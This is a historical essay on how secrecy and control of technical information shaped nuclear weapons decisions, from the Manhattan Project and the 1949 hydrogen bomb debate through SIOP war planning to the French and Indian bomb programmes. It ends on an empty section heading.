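The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the bomb project as a member of the British team. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to agree on controls and avoid an arms race. He got further than most critics, meeting Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Roosevelt was friendly, but in September he and Churchill rejected the idea and agreed that officials should look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.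 Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe).

Churchill had some grounds for concern. Bohr had discussed the project with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice with no official part in it, and had received a letter from a Soviet physicist inviting him to Moscow. But he had shown the letter to British intelligence, and several of Churchill's advisers defended him. Zaidi and Dafoe list Bohr among the people Groves discredited, but here the suspicion came from the two heads of government. They already had the facts that Bohr had, and they did not need to keep him ignorant to win the argument.

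Groves was more directly involved in Szilard's case. In 1942 he drafted a letter asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused to sign it. In July 1945, Szilard was collecting signatures from project scientists for a petition to Truman about the use of the bomb. On 4 July, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, asking what Szilard had told Cherwell when they met in Washington more than two years earlier. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) reproduces the letters and explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secrets at that meeting.

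Cherwell's answer was no help. He recalled that Szilard had worried about an arms race and had complained that compartmentalization went too far in America. But when Cherwell raised a point from their earlier work at Oxford, Szilard refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government. Cherwell described Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness".

Groves had written that he was collecting all the facts to prevent "any unjustified action", and an officer with honest doubts might have written the same letter. The timing suggests that the petition had at least increased his interest. He could contain the petition without proving anything against its author. The scientists sent it through Army channels, Groves held it for about a week, and Truman apparently never saw it.

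Suspicion probably did not decide the outcome in either case. Nobody questioned Stimson's loyalty, yet he did not get his way either when he advised Truman to approach the Soviet Union in September 1945. The accusations probably mattered more afterwards, because they showed other scientists what they might face if they pressed the same argument.

### Why Groves lost the contest over the consultants

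The State Department's committee on international control had five members: Acheson, Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. Groves wanted the committee to rely on his own technical advisers instead of the panel that Lilienthal came to lead. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he almost ended the panel. They do not explain why he failed, but the committee's membership may be the reason.

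Byrnes had given the study to the State Department, so Groves had no right to choose its advisers and was only one of five committee members. He could not tell Bush and Conant that they knew too little to judge, because both had supervised him during the war and knew about the uranium. The consultants were also hard to exclude as security risks. Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric came from companies that had worked on the bomb, and Groves himself had insisted on clearing Oppenheimer in 1943. Groves usually had an advantage because the people he faced lacked the facts or he could question their discretion, but neither was true of this group.

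While the consultants were working, the political mood shifted in Groves's favour after newspapers reported on spying in February 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves may have been the newspapers' confidential source, although some historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge, and some scientists became less willing to support international control. The consultants still finished their report in March, and Groves signed the letter submitting it to Byrnes.

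### The hydrogen bomb reaches Truman

The hydrogen bomb, which scientists called the Super, would use a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fused. In theory, adding more hydrogen would always make a bigger explosion. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the proposed weapon as a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Scientists had worked on the idea since 1942, and Oppenheimer had described it to Byrnes and other officials in May 1945. Yet Hewlett and Duncan report that in October 1949, more than four years into his presidency, Truman seemed to know nothing about it.

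Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, brought the Super to President Truman's attention. After the Soviet test, Strauss wanted a "quantum jump" in weapons, but he expected his colleagues to resist. On 5 October he had lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, whom he knew from the Navy, and asked whether the president was aware of the Super. Souers did not think so. When Souers raised it, Truman was immediately interested and wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, later claimed that his memorandum to his fellow commissioners had started the whole discussion.

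Others were already lobbying for the Super, which the physicist Edward Teller had pursued since the war. On 7 October Teller met at Los Alamos with Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and Lawrence's colleague Luis Alvarez. He told them they could help most by persuading the commission to build a reactor for tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb seemed to need. Lawrence and Alvarez were in Washington the next day, and on 10 October a California congressman took them to lunch with McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lawrence also asked an Army general to get the Joint Chiefs to request the weapon.

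McMahon wrote to Truman on 1 November and sent a second letter of 5,000 words later that month. He argued that there was no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the Super first.

### What the advisers argued

The commission's official scientific advice came from its nine-member General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight members met at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recorded hearing from a senior State Department official, the commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so its members were hardly outsiders.

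All eight committee members opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. As Hewlett and Duncan summarize the report, the theory was incomplete and the bomb might need large amounts of tritium, which would require more reactors. Even so, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members worried more that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, and that building it would therefore extend a policy of exterminating civilians. They also thought the United States had enough fission bombs to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it.

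They disagreed about what to do next. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country to invite others to join a pledge, and would presumably have accepted development if that failed. Members' positions were less fixed than later accounts imply. Galison and Bernstein point out that Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again before October 1949.

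Three of the five commissioners sided against immediate development. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission normally decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but it considered this decision too far-reaching. It reported to Truman on 9 November. He asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now secretary of state, to study the question.

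Only 35 people had a formal part in the decision, not counting the Joint Chiefs and various staff: nine advisers, five commissioners, two cabinet secretaries, 18 members of the Joint Committee and the president. Other scientists with clearances argued informally. Galison and Bernstein name about 25 scientists who took sides, including several already counted among the 35. Some may have joined in only after Truman decided.

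### What secrecy kept out

Most scientists and almost the entire public knew nothing about the debate over the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, until it was nearly over. Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the Super on a New York television programme on 1 November, but no newspaper reported it until the Washington Post did on 18 November. McMahon had just urged Truman to put the whole question to the American people, but Truman then called in McMahon and the attorney general and told them to stop the leaks.

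Secrecy also divided the few participants. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the commission gave the Defense Department all its technical information and received almost nothing about military plans in return. Louis Johnson had already refused to let the commission, the "producer" of bombs, help the military, the "consumer", decide how many it needed. Defense officials kept saying they did not know what military value the Super would have. Paul Fine, a physicist on the commission's staff, calculated that unless the new bombs were very large, they would destroy barely more area than fission bombs made with the same materials and plants. He asked whether there were enough targets for bombs that big, but the military did not give the commission a detailed answer.

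On 13 January 1950 the Joint Chiefs completed a reply to the advisory committee. Lilienthal wanted to send it to Oppenheimer, but Truman considered it confidential advice to himself and would not let it go beyond the commissioners. The scientists therefore could not respond to the main official criticism of their report. A week later, the Joint Committee heard the military's case from two Defense witnesses. McMahon told his colleagues that Oppenheimer and the other advisers had gone far beyond their competence by objecting on moral and political grounds. His criticism was partly fair, because physicists have no special authority on morals, but it also applied to the chiefs, whose paper discussed morality too.

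The three men who had studied the question for Truman saw him at about 12:35 on 31 January and left before 12:45. Lilienthal began to argue that the decision would confirm the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not spoken on television, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. If he meant it, publicity had hurt the bomb's opponents, who might have done better with tighter secrecy. Truman's public statement, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, said that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. That afternoon Lilienthal told the members of the advisory committee that they would have to stay silent.

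The information that most needed wider discussion was probably technical. Nobody knew how to build the weapon, but McMahon told the Senate two days later that the president had chosen correctly, and spoke as if it were nearly ready for production. The director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, found that some physicists thought only engineering problems remained, and had trouble correcting them without breaking security rules. In March the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam finished hand calculations on Teller's design and concluded that the model was "a fizzle". The United States did test a hydrogen device in November 1952, within the committee's five years, but it used a different design that Ulam and Teller developed in 1951.

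More open debate might have exposed the weak design sooner, though it probably would not have changed Truman's decision. The Soviet test had frightened Congress, the Joint Chiefs thought it intolerable for Moscow alone to have the Super, and the State Department had found little prospect of an agreement. Truman also had the advisory committee's main arguments in writing, although secrecy prevented its members from defending them.

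### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide on the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the commission, now chaired by Strauss, brought charges, including that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954 and voted two to one against him. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one not to restore his clearance.

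The Atomic Energy Commission could have stopped consulting Oppenheimer without a hearing, as Rabi told the board. But if he had kept his clearance, he could still have advised other agencies. Once he lost it, any official who discussed weapon designs with him would have been giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, so even officials who wanted his opinion could not show him the material they wanted him to assess. He could still write and speak in public, but his knowledge of the weapons would become more outdated each year, and opponents could point that out.

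Unequal access also affected the hearing. Oppenheimer's lawyers did not have clearances and had to leave the room during secret testimony. The commission's lawyer could use government files that the defence had not seen, and board members read the FBI's file on Oppenheimer before the hearing began. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss.

In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to strip J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said the process was flawed and violated the commission's own regulations, and that more evidence of bias had since emerged. According to the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US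 says*, her order noted that the commission had not accused Oppenheimer of mishandling secrets or questioned his loyalty to the country. The commission instead found "fundamental defects" in his character. Granholm said its leaders wanted to discredit him in public debates over nuclear weapons policy.

Some people still think the commission was right to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance, as The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* argues. They usually cite his many Communist friends and relatives and his lies to Army security officers in 1943. His friend Haakon Chevalier had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he later gave the officers a false account of the approach and for months would not name Chevalier. He admitted at the hearing that he had made the story up. Some historians have also concluded that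 he belonged to a secret Communist group before the war and concealed it. Defenders of the decision argue that a clearance is a privilege, and that an official who lies to security officers should lose it whatever he thinks of the hydrogen bomb. The commission's majority said it was not relying on his advice about the bomb.

This is a serious argument, and an unfair hearing does not prove that a fair one would have cleared Oppenheimer. But the commission had known most of the facts when it cleared him in 1947, with Strauss's agreement. Groves had known about the lies since 1943 and kept him at Los Alamos, though he testified in 1954 that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as it then stood. The government had tightened its security standards in between, which explains part of the change. But Oppenheimer had also lost a major policy dispute and made powerful enemies, and it is hard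 to believe that the commission would have pursued an old case so aggressively against a supporter of the hydrogen bomb.

### Secrets on both sides

Oppenheimer, like Groves and Strauss, gained from deciding who knew what. Zaidi and Dafoe treat his idea of denaturing reactor fuel as the technical foundation of his scheme for control. Few of the consultants he taught in 1946 could have found the weakness in that idea, and most of the physicists who might have found it had no part in the study.

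Oppenheimer may have kept a dissenting view from the advisory committee in 1949. Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe during the committee's October meeting, had written to him beforehand that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the Super. Hewlett and Duncan say it was never clear whether Oppenheimer discussed this letter with the other members. If he did not, he withheld the committee's only opinion that leaned in favor of the Super, and the report looked more unanimous than it was. Opponents of the Super also tried to limit who could speak. John Manley, the committee's secretary, suggested that Teller cancel a meeting with McMahon, saying it would only confuse the situation.

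Strauss was partly an outsider at first, because he was in the minority on the commission and had no regular way to reach the president. He succeeded because he knew Souers. Both sides used secret knowledge and personal access, and after 1949 the Super's supporters had more of each.

Spies also gave the government a real reason to restrict access. On 2 February 1950, two days after Truman's decision, the commissioners learned that Fuchs had been a Soviet agent. While at Los Alamos, he had discussed American ideas about the hydrogen bomb. Two generals reviewed what he knew and concluded that it could significantly help the Soviet programme. On 24 February Louis Johnson used their assessment to propose an all-out effort to build the bomb.

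Fuchs got into the Manhattan Project because the British vouched for him, and he attracted little attention during the war. Meanwhile, Groves spent years looking for evidence against Szilard, who argued with him openly. A spy has good reason to avoid arguments, so officials who treat dissent as a warning sign are likely to investigate the wrong people. Stricter vetting might still have caught Fuchs, because the British authorities had a record that he had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain.

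## Preparing the options in secret: war planners and atomic energy commissions

When Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb, he had his advisers' objections in writing and knew that he could refuse. A decision-maker has less choice when the agency that understands the technology also designs the options. She can approve or reject the plans she sees, but she may not know which others the agency discarded or never tried to write. American nuclear war planners gained this influence after 1960. The atomic energy agencies of France and India had some of it, although historians disagree about how much.

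### One plan for every bomb

By the late 1950s several American commands had their own nuclear weapons and often planned to hit the same places. In August 1960 President Eisenhower agreed that a single staff should write one plan for all of them, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The staff worked near Omaha, Nebraska, at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also directed the staff.

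Air Force leaders had also wanted command of the Navy's missile submarines. General Glenn Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls that they dropped that demand and asked only for a joint plan and a planning staff in Omaha. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) shows that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, saw the advantage this would give them and warned Eisenhower that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would find it very hard to review target lists that another agency had drawn up.

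SAC's supporters said that only its headquarters had the computers for the job, and this apparently persuaded Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates. Burke's staff investigated the claim and concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work, but they did not reach that conclusion until October, after Eisenhower had made his decision.

The planners' superiors formally kept all their authority. The Joint Chiefs wrote the targeting policy, and they, Gates or the president could reject the plan. But the final policy did not rank the kinds of target, so the planners ranked them. Gates and the Joint Chiefs flew to Omaha for briefings on 1 December, and the chiefs accepted the plan about a week later. It took effect in April 1961.

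If the United States had struck first on warning of a Soviet attack, the full plan called for launching more than 3,200 nuclear weapons at 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. In retaliation, the forces on high alert would have launched 1,706 weapons at 725 targets. Either way, the targets included at least 130 cities. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, asked whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. General Thomas Power reportedly hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan".

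### A technical figure that set the size of the arsenal

Much of this excess came from the damage criteria, the required probability of destroying each target. Suppose each weapon has a 75 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target, and failures are independent. One weapon meets a 70 percent requirement. A 90 percent requirement takes two, which together destroy the target 94 percent of the time. A 99 percent requirement takes four, because three succeed only 98.4 percent of the time.

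The real calculations were more complicated, but the results were similar. When Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's new secretary of defense, visited Omaha in February 1961, the Pentagon scientist Herbert York told him that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double them. So an official who approved 90 percent as a sensible engineering standard was also deciding how many bombs the country needed.

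The planners also measured destruction by blast alone, ignoring fire and radiation. When McNamara asked how many weapons they would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, they said three 80-kiloton bombs. The United States had destroyed Nagasaki with one 22-kiloton bomb. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that the plan exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits on radiation.

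A planner could defend some of these choices. Blast is easier to predict than fire, which depends on the weather, and a commander who underestimates the force he needs may lose the war. But each cautious assumption added weapons to the plan, and few people outside Omaha could see how the assumptions combined.

### What civilians could see

The planners protected the SIOP with a new secrecy category, Extremely Sensitive Information. Clearance rules had already kept senior civilians from learning basic facts. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) describes a meeting in the 1950s at which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that an attack with hydrogen bombs would cause tremendous destruction. Because other people in the room lacked the right clearance, his adviser Gerard Smith had to wait for another chance to tell him that Soviet casualties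 would be in the tens of millions.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, thought the military was deliberately hiding war plans from its civilian superiors. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that the Joint Chiefs had kept the existence of an annual plan, the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, from the office of the secretary of defense, and that their staff had orders not to use its name in letters to that office. Air Force officers let him read the plan, and Ellsberg (1960) drew up *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), 1960*. By his account, McNamara's deputy later sent the Joint Chiefs a list of such questions, partly to show them that civilians had read the plan. Ellsberg also told Democracy Now! that even the chiefs could hardly get the targets from the Strategic Air Command.

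According to The Intercept (2021), Ellsberg arranged in 1961 for the White House to ask the Joint Chiefs, over Kennedy's signature, how many people would die if the United States carried out its plans for general war. Ellsberg recalled that the answer came quickly, in a graph that started at 275 million dead in the Soviet Union and China and rose to 325 million within six months. The historian Fred Kaplan, working from Navy files, found an estimate of 285 million for the full plan. The military had the figure, or could produce it in days, but seems not to have volunteered it.

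Ellsberg wrote this more than fifty years later, and nobody has confirmed all of it. Unredacted (2011), a blog about government secrecy, reported that the chairman's reply about casualties was still classified. Ellsberg's story of a hidden plan should also be kept separate from the history of the SIOP, which Gates had approved and McNamara went to Omaha to hear about. Both secretaries knew that the SIOP existed and roughly how large it was. The people who wrote it briefed them, but the secretaries did not have the target data they would have needed to write a different plan.

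### Kistiakowsky's review and McNamara's options

In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with two assistants to get independent information about the war plan. Power's staff cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president giving him about as much authority as the secretary of defense. Kistiakowsky reported that the damage criteria might lead to overkill and inflate the military's demands for weapons. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

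Eisenhower nevertheless let the plan go ahead. He had less than three months left in office, and Kistiakowsky himself called the plan the best that could be expected in the circumstances and advised adopting it. Through an independent review, Eisenhower had learned what was wrong with the plan, but the review could not provide another one. The only alternative ready for use was the set of separate, overlapping plans that the SIOP was supposed to replace.

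The Kennedy administration came closer to writing one. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, proposed a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces to replace the SIOP's opening strike. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes his paper for Kennedy's military adviser. Six days later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs presented the existing plan to Kennedy. The text of his talk, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS2056 281 SIOP 62 Brief 13 SEP 1961* (1961), lists the plan's objectives as destroying nuclear forces and attacking cities. The planners argued that the SIOP worked only as a whole and that leaving out any kind of target would make it less effective. A civilian could not easily check this without their data.

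McNamara pressed for choices, and the next version, SIOP-63, offered some, including attacks on military targets only. The attacks remained so large that an insider called them "five choices for massive retaliation". McNamara apparently was not satisfied either. According to the National Security Archive (2018), he was confident that he and the president could improvise an attack without using the SIOP's options. Bomber crews and missile officers trained for the written plan, so it is unclear whether they could have carried out an improvised one.

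The pattern continued for decades. In 1971, the smallest preemptive option called for about 3,200 bombs and warheads against some 1,700 installations, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In 1974, Henry Kissinger asked for a limited response to a Soviet invasion of Iran, and the Joint Chiefs proposed striking the southern Soviet Union with 200 nuclear weapons. "This is a limited option?" he reportedly screamed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility*. Burr writes that presidents Carter and Reagan ordered more flexible options, but the planners in Omaha worked without reference to them because no civilians were checking the result. Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s.

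### The target data reach the Pentagon

The most thorough review began in 1989 under Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, with the support of Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney. Kaplan tells the story in *The Bomb* (2020), and Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, a blogger's notes on the book, gives many of his details. Miller suspected that the war plan ignored the secretary's directives, but could not prove it. Then a lieutenant colonel from the planning staff gave him the "Blue Book", a thick manual of the formulas for matching weapons to targets. The officer may have joined Miller's office partly to keep an eye on him. Miller's team also got the target database.

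They learned that the option meant to spare cities took only 24 of them off the target list. Bombs could still have hit those 24, because the planners counted as "urban" only the area where most residents lived, and many factories, bases and government buildings stood outside it. The smallest "limited" attack would have launched nearly 1,000 missiles. Soviet radar could distinguish only about 200, so it would have looked to Moscow like an all-out attack. The plan also assigned 725 weapons to the transport network, using rules that ignored whether the army used a particular bridge or railway yard.

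Miller's aide Gil Klinger drew a circle with a fifty-mile radius around Moscow on a map and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it, a figure The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* also reports. Sixty-nine were aimed at a single missile-defence site. The team could not reduce that number because the rules required near certainty of destroying it and SAC's intelligence staff rated the defences highly. After the Cold War, Western inspectors found that the site could not have shot down anything.

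Klinger also asked the planners how many weapons they needed to defend the country. They had never worked it out. Since 1960 a rule had prohibited them from calculating requirements, because the Navy feared that the Air Force would use such figures to control its budget. They took the weapons SAC had and assigned them to targets. Meanwhile, a former SAC commander told the Senate that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets. The planners had information that would have revealed the excess, but nobody had the job of adding it up, so they were not simply hiding a known excess from their superiors. Officers on the Joint Staff in Washington, who had resisted Miller's questions, were surprised too.

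Miller's team cut the requirement from about 12,000 strategic weapons to 5,888, and later cuts brought it to about 3,500. In April 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* described a smaller change, the removal of 1,000 to 2,000 or more targets from a list of about 8,500. The two accounts are compatible because removing duplicate weapons does not remove their target from the list.

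They disagree more about who deserves the credit. The newspaper's sources said that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review. Kaplan gives the main role to Miller and his civilian colleagues, and the Arms Control Association notes in its review of the book that his sympathies lie with the civilians who fought overkill. Both groups probably mattered. General Lee Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, promised to examine every target himself. The timing also helped, since by then Eastern Europe had left the Soviet bloc and Congress wanted to spend less. In a later talk, *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Butler called the secrecy around nuclear weapons "virtually impenetrable".

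Lack of data does not fully explain why civilians lost control. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of American civil-military relations, argues that civilian leaders often defer to the military even when they have other good sources, because opposing generals in public is politically damaging. President Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and heard competing advice from inside and outside government, but the military's preferences largely prevailed. The political explanation also fits McNamara, who thought in 1961 that 1,000 land-based missiles were more than the country needed but, by Kaplan's account, told White House aides that he could not recommend fewer without a revolt by the chiefs. It fits the long neglect of the SIOP less well, because civilians repeatedly ordered changes and did not find out for years that the planners had not made them.

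Little of this was visible from outside. *Strategic Weapons*, a 1991 description of the system by GAO, the congressional audit office, lists the secretary of defense's office as the source of civilian oversight and calls the link between targeting and the size of the arsenal indirect. Both statements were formally correct. Access stayed narrow after the review. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) found that very few people in the White House or Congress had read the SIOP, and that the planners' expertise continued to shape policy.

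### How France drifted towards a bomb

French ministers had the authority to order or forbid a bomb programme, but for several years none of them clearly did either. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government had created the atomic energy commission (CEA, by its French initials) in October 1945. Its founding ordinance covered science, industry and national defence, placed it directly under the prime minister, and gave it more freedom over its money than an ordinary ministry had.

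In *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965), the American political scientist Lawrence Scheinman argued that this independence let a small group of CEA administrators, military officers and sympathetic politicians advance a weapons programme while cabinets avoided the question. Pierre Guillaumat, an engineer, ran the CEA from 1951 to 1958, during which ten men served as prime minister before de Gaulle returned to power. A new prime minister relied on Guillaumat and his colleagues to learn what the CEA was doing, and usually lost office before he could do much about it.

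The CEA's choice of reactor mattered most. In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan for reactors at Marcoule, in the Rhône valley, that would run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The plan made sense for civilian purposes alone, because France had its own uranium but no enrichment plant, and engineers expected to use plutonium in later power stations. It would also give France the material for a weapon. Communist deputies understood this and proposed an amendment to rule out military use, but a large majority rejected it.

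The deputies therefore knew what plutonium could do. Many of them may have been happy to vote for electricity and decide about the bomb later. But each year of reactor construction made a bomb quicker and cheaper to build, so a government that put off the decision still brought the bomb closer. The CEA could gain from this without hiding the military use of its reactors.

Secrecy mattered more after 26 December 1954, when Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France met ministers, officers and scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. Participants later disagreed about whether he had approved a bomb or only more research, and Mendès France preferred the second version. Within days the CEA set up a weapons section under the vague name Bureau d'études générales (general studies office). Mendès France's government fell in February 1955, and the next prime minister, Edgar Faure, said publicly that France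 would not build a bomb. But in May, ministers in Faure's government signed a secret agreement to move defence funds to the CEA.

Guy Mollet, who took office early in 1956, at first wanted France to give up nuclear weapons as part of a European atomic community. He moved away from this position during the year. After American pressure forced France and Britain out of Suez, his government let the CEA and the defence ministry prepare for a nuclear test. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard, who had sponsored the 1952 plan as a junior minister, signed an order to be ready for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle confirmed the order when he returned to power, and France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960.

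Scheinman wrote only five years after the test and without the government's archives. Later historians, including Georges-Henri Soutou and Dominique Mongin, had more documents and found more political direction. They treat the December 1954 meeting as a real decision, as does the political scientist Jacques Hymans in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). Gabrielle Hecht, in *The Radiance of France* (1998), thinks the line between technical and political choices is misleading, because the engineers at Marcoule were making policy when they chose a design.

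The later accounts are more convincing about the ministers, since Faure's cabinet must have known about an agreement that its own members signed. Scheinman is still persuasive about continuity, since the CEA kept preparing the same option under governments that favoured it, opposed it or said nothing. The secrecy also suited the ministers. Parliament and the public could not hold them responsible for a programme that officially did not exist, and a prime minister could choose how much to learn about it. Gaillard's order ended the ambiguity, and work on the bomb continued. Guillaumat left the CEA in 1958 to become de Gaulle's minister for the armed forces.

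### Bhabha's direct line

India's atomic energy programme depended even more on one person. Homi Bhabha, a physicist and friend of Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, persuaded him to make atomic energy a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1948 let the government keep almost any information about atomic energy secret. During the debate, assembly member Krishnamurthy Rao complained that the bill required more secrecy than Britain's law, which was aimed mainly at military work. Nehru admitted he did not know how to separate peaceful uses from military ones.

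Bhabha chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1948. In 1954 he also became the top civil servant in a new Department of Atomic Energy, which reported to the prime minister and had its headquarters in Bombay, about 700 miles from the ministries in Delhi. He proposed policy as chairman and carried it out as head of the department, and only the prime minister could overrule him. A new act in 1962 tightened the rules on disclosure. Itty Abraham argues in *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb* (1998) that secrecy shielded the programme from scrutiny by other departments and scientists, including of its slow progress towards generating electricity.

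Nehru died in May 1964. His successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had no scientific training and no long friendship with Bhabha, but he inherited the arrangement. Early that October, Bhabha told reporters in London that India could explode an atomic bomb within 18 months of deciding to. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

### The price of a bomb

On 24 October Bhabha said on All India Radio that a 10-kiloton explosion would cost about $350,000, or 1.75 million rupees, and a two-megaton one about $600,000, or 3 million rupees. He estimated that fifty atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, then about $21 million, and fifty hydrogen bombs about 150 million rupees. He called this small compared with many countries' military budgets.

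The figures came from American officials, who were promoting nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours in a programme called Plowshare and had published what they expected to charge for each one. George Perkovich explains in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) that these prices did not apply to India because they assumed a huge existing industry. They left out the cost of the reactors and plants that made the plutonium and the years of research and testing behind the designs. They also left out the aircraft or missiles needed to deliver a bomb, and everything needed to protect and control an arsenal.

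India's own reactor shows how large the gap was. The CIRUS reactor near Bombay, which Canada had supplied, could make roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the Nagasaki bomb had used about 6. CIRUS would therefore have needed about thirty years to make enough plutonium for fifty such bombs. Nobody in India knew how to build a two-megaton hydrogen bomb. In 1967 a United Nations expert group estimated that a country starting a small programme would spend $104 million to make ten plutonium bombs over ten years. That is about $10 million per bomb, or thirty times Bhabha's figure, excluding missiles and bombers.

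The figures were American, and Bhabha said so. He used them in an appeal for disarmament, arguing that because bombs were cheap, the great powers should act before more countries built them. But in the same broadcast he said that nuclear weapons could deter a much stronger state, and China, which had defeated India in 1962, had just become a nuclear power. Perkovich reads the speech as part of a campaign to win support for a bomb option. The choice of figures supports this reading, because Bhabha relied on American numbers even though he knew better than anyone in India what his own reactors had cost.

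Few people in Delhi could have spotted what the American prices omitted, though any foreign expert could have. The department kept its costs and plans secret, and Shastri had no other group of nuclear scientists to ask. Bhabha thus had an advantage in expertise as well as secrecy, and the audience was inclined to believe him because he was the most famous scientist in India.

Shastri opposed building a bomb partly because India was poor and short of food. Bhabha's broadcast undercut that argument, because members of Shastri's Congress party who wanted a bomb could now say that India's leading expert thought it was cheap. At a party meeting in Guntur in November, Shastri and his allies replied with estimates of hundreds of millions of rupees for a single bomb, more than a hundred times Bhabha's figure. Their estimates may have been as badly supported as his. The public heard both, but only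 Bhabha's department had the records to test them.

Shastri won the vote on party policy but compromised. On 27 November he told parliament that India would not make nuclear weapons but was willing to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful work such as tunnelling. He then let Bhabha begin studying an underground explosion. A tunnelling explosive relies on much the same physics as a bomb, so Bhabha had permission to do most of the early work on a weapon while official policy still ruled one out.

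The Chinese test would have put Shastri under pressure whatever Bhabha said about prices, and several opposition politicians already wanted a bomb before Bhabha's broadcast. Bhabha's low figures probably did more to weaken Shastri's best argument than to change anyone's mind about China. Calling Shastri's decision a "concession" also understates how much control he kept, since he approved a study, not a test, and could have ended it.

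Shastri died on 11 January 1966, and Bhabha died in an air crash less than two weeks later. The new head of the atomic energy programme, the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, doubted that a bomb would make India safer. He stopped the work on explosives and told reporters that a real deterrent would require an entire defence system, not just a bomb. According to Perkovich, scientists at the Bombay laboratory resumed the design work within about two years, and it is not clear how much of it Sarabhai had approved. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, under Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and called the test peaceful.

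## How information monopolies end

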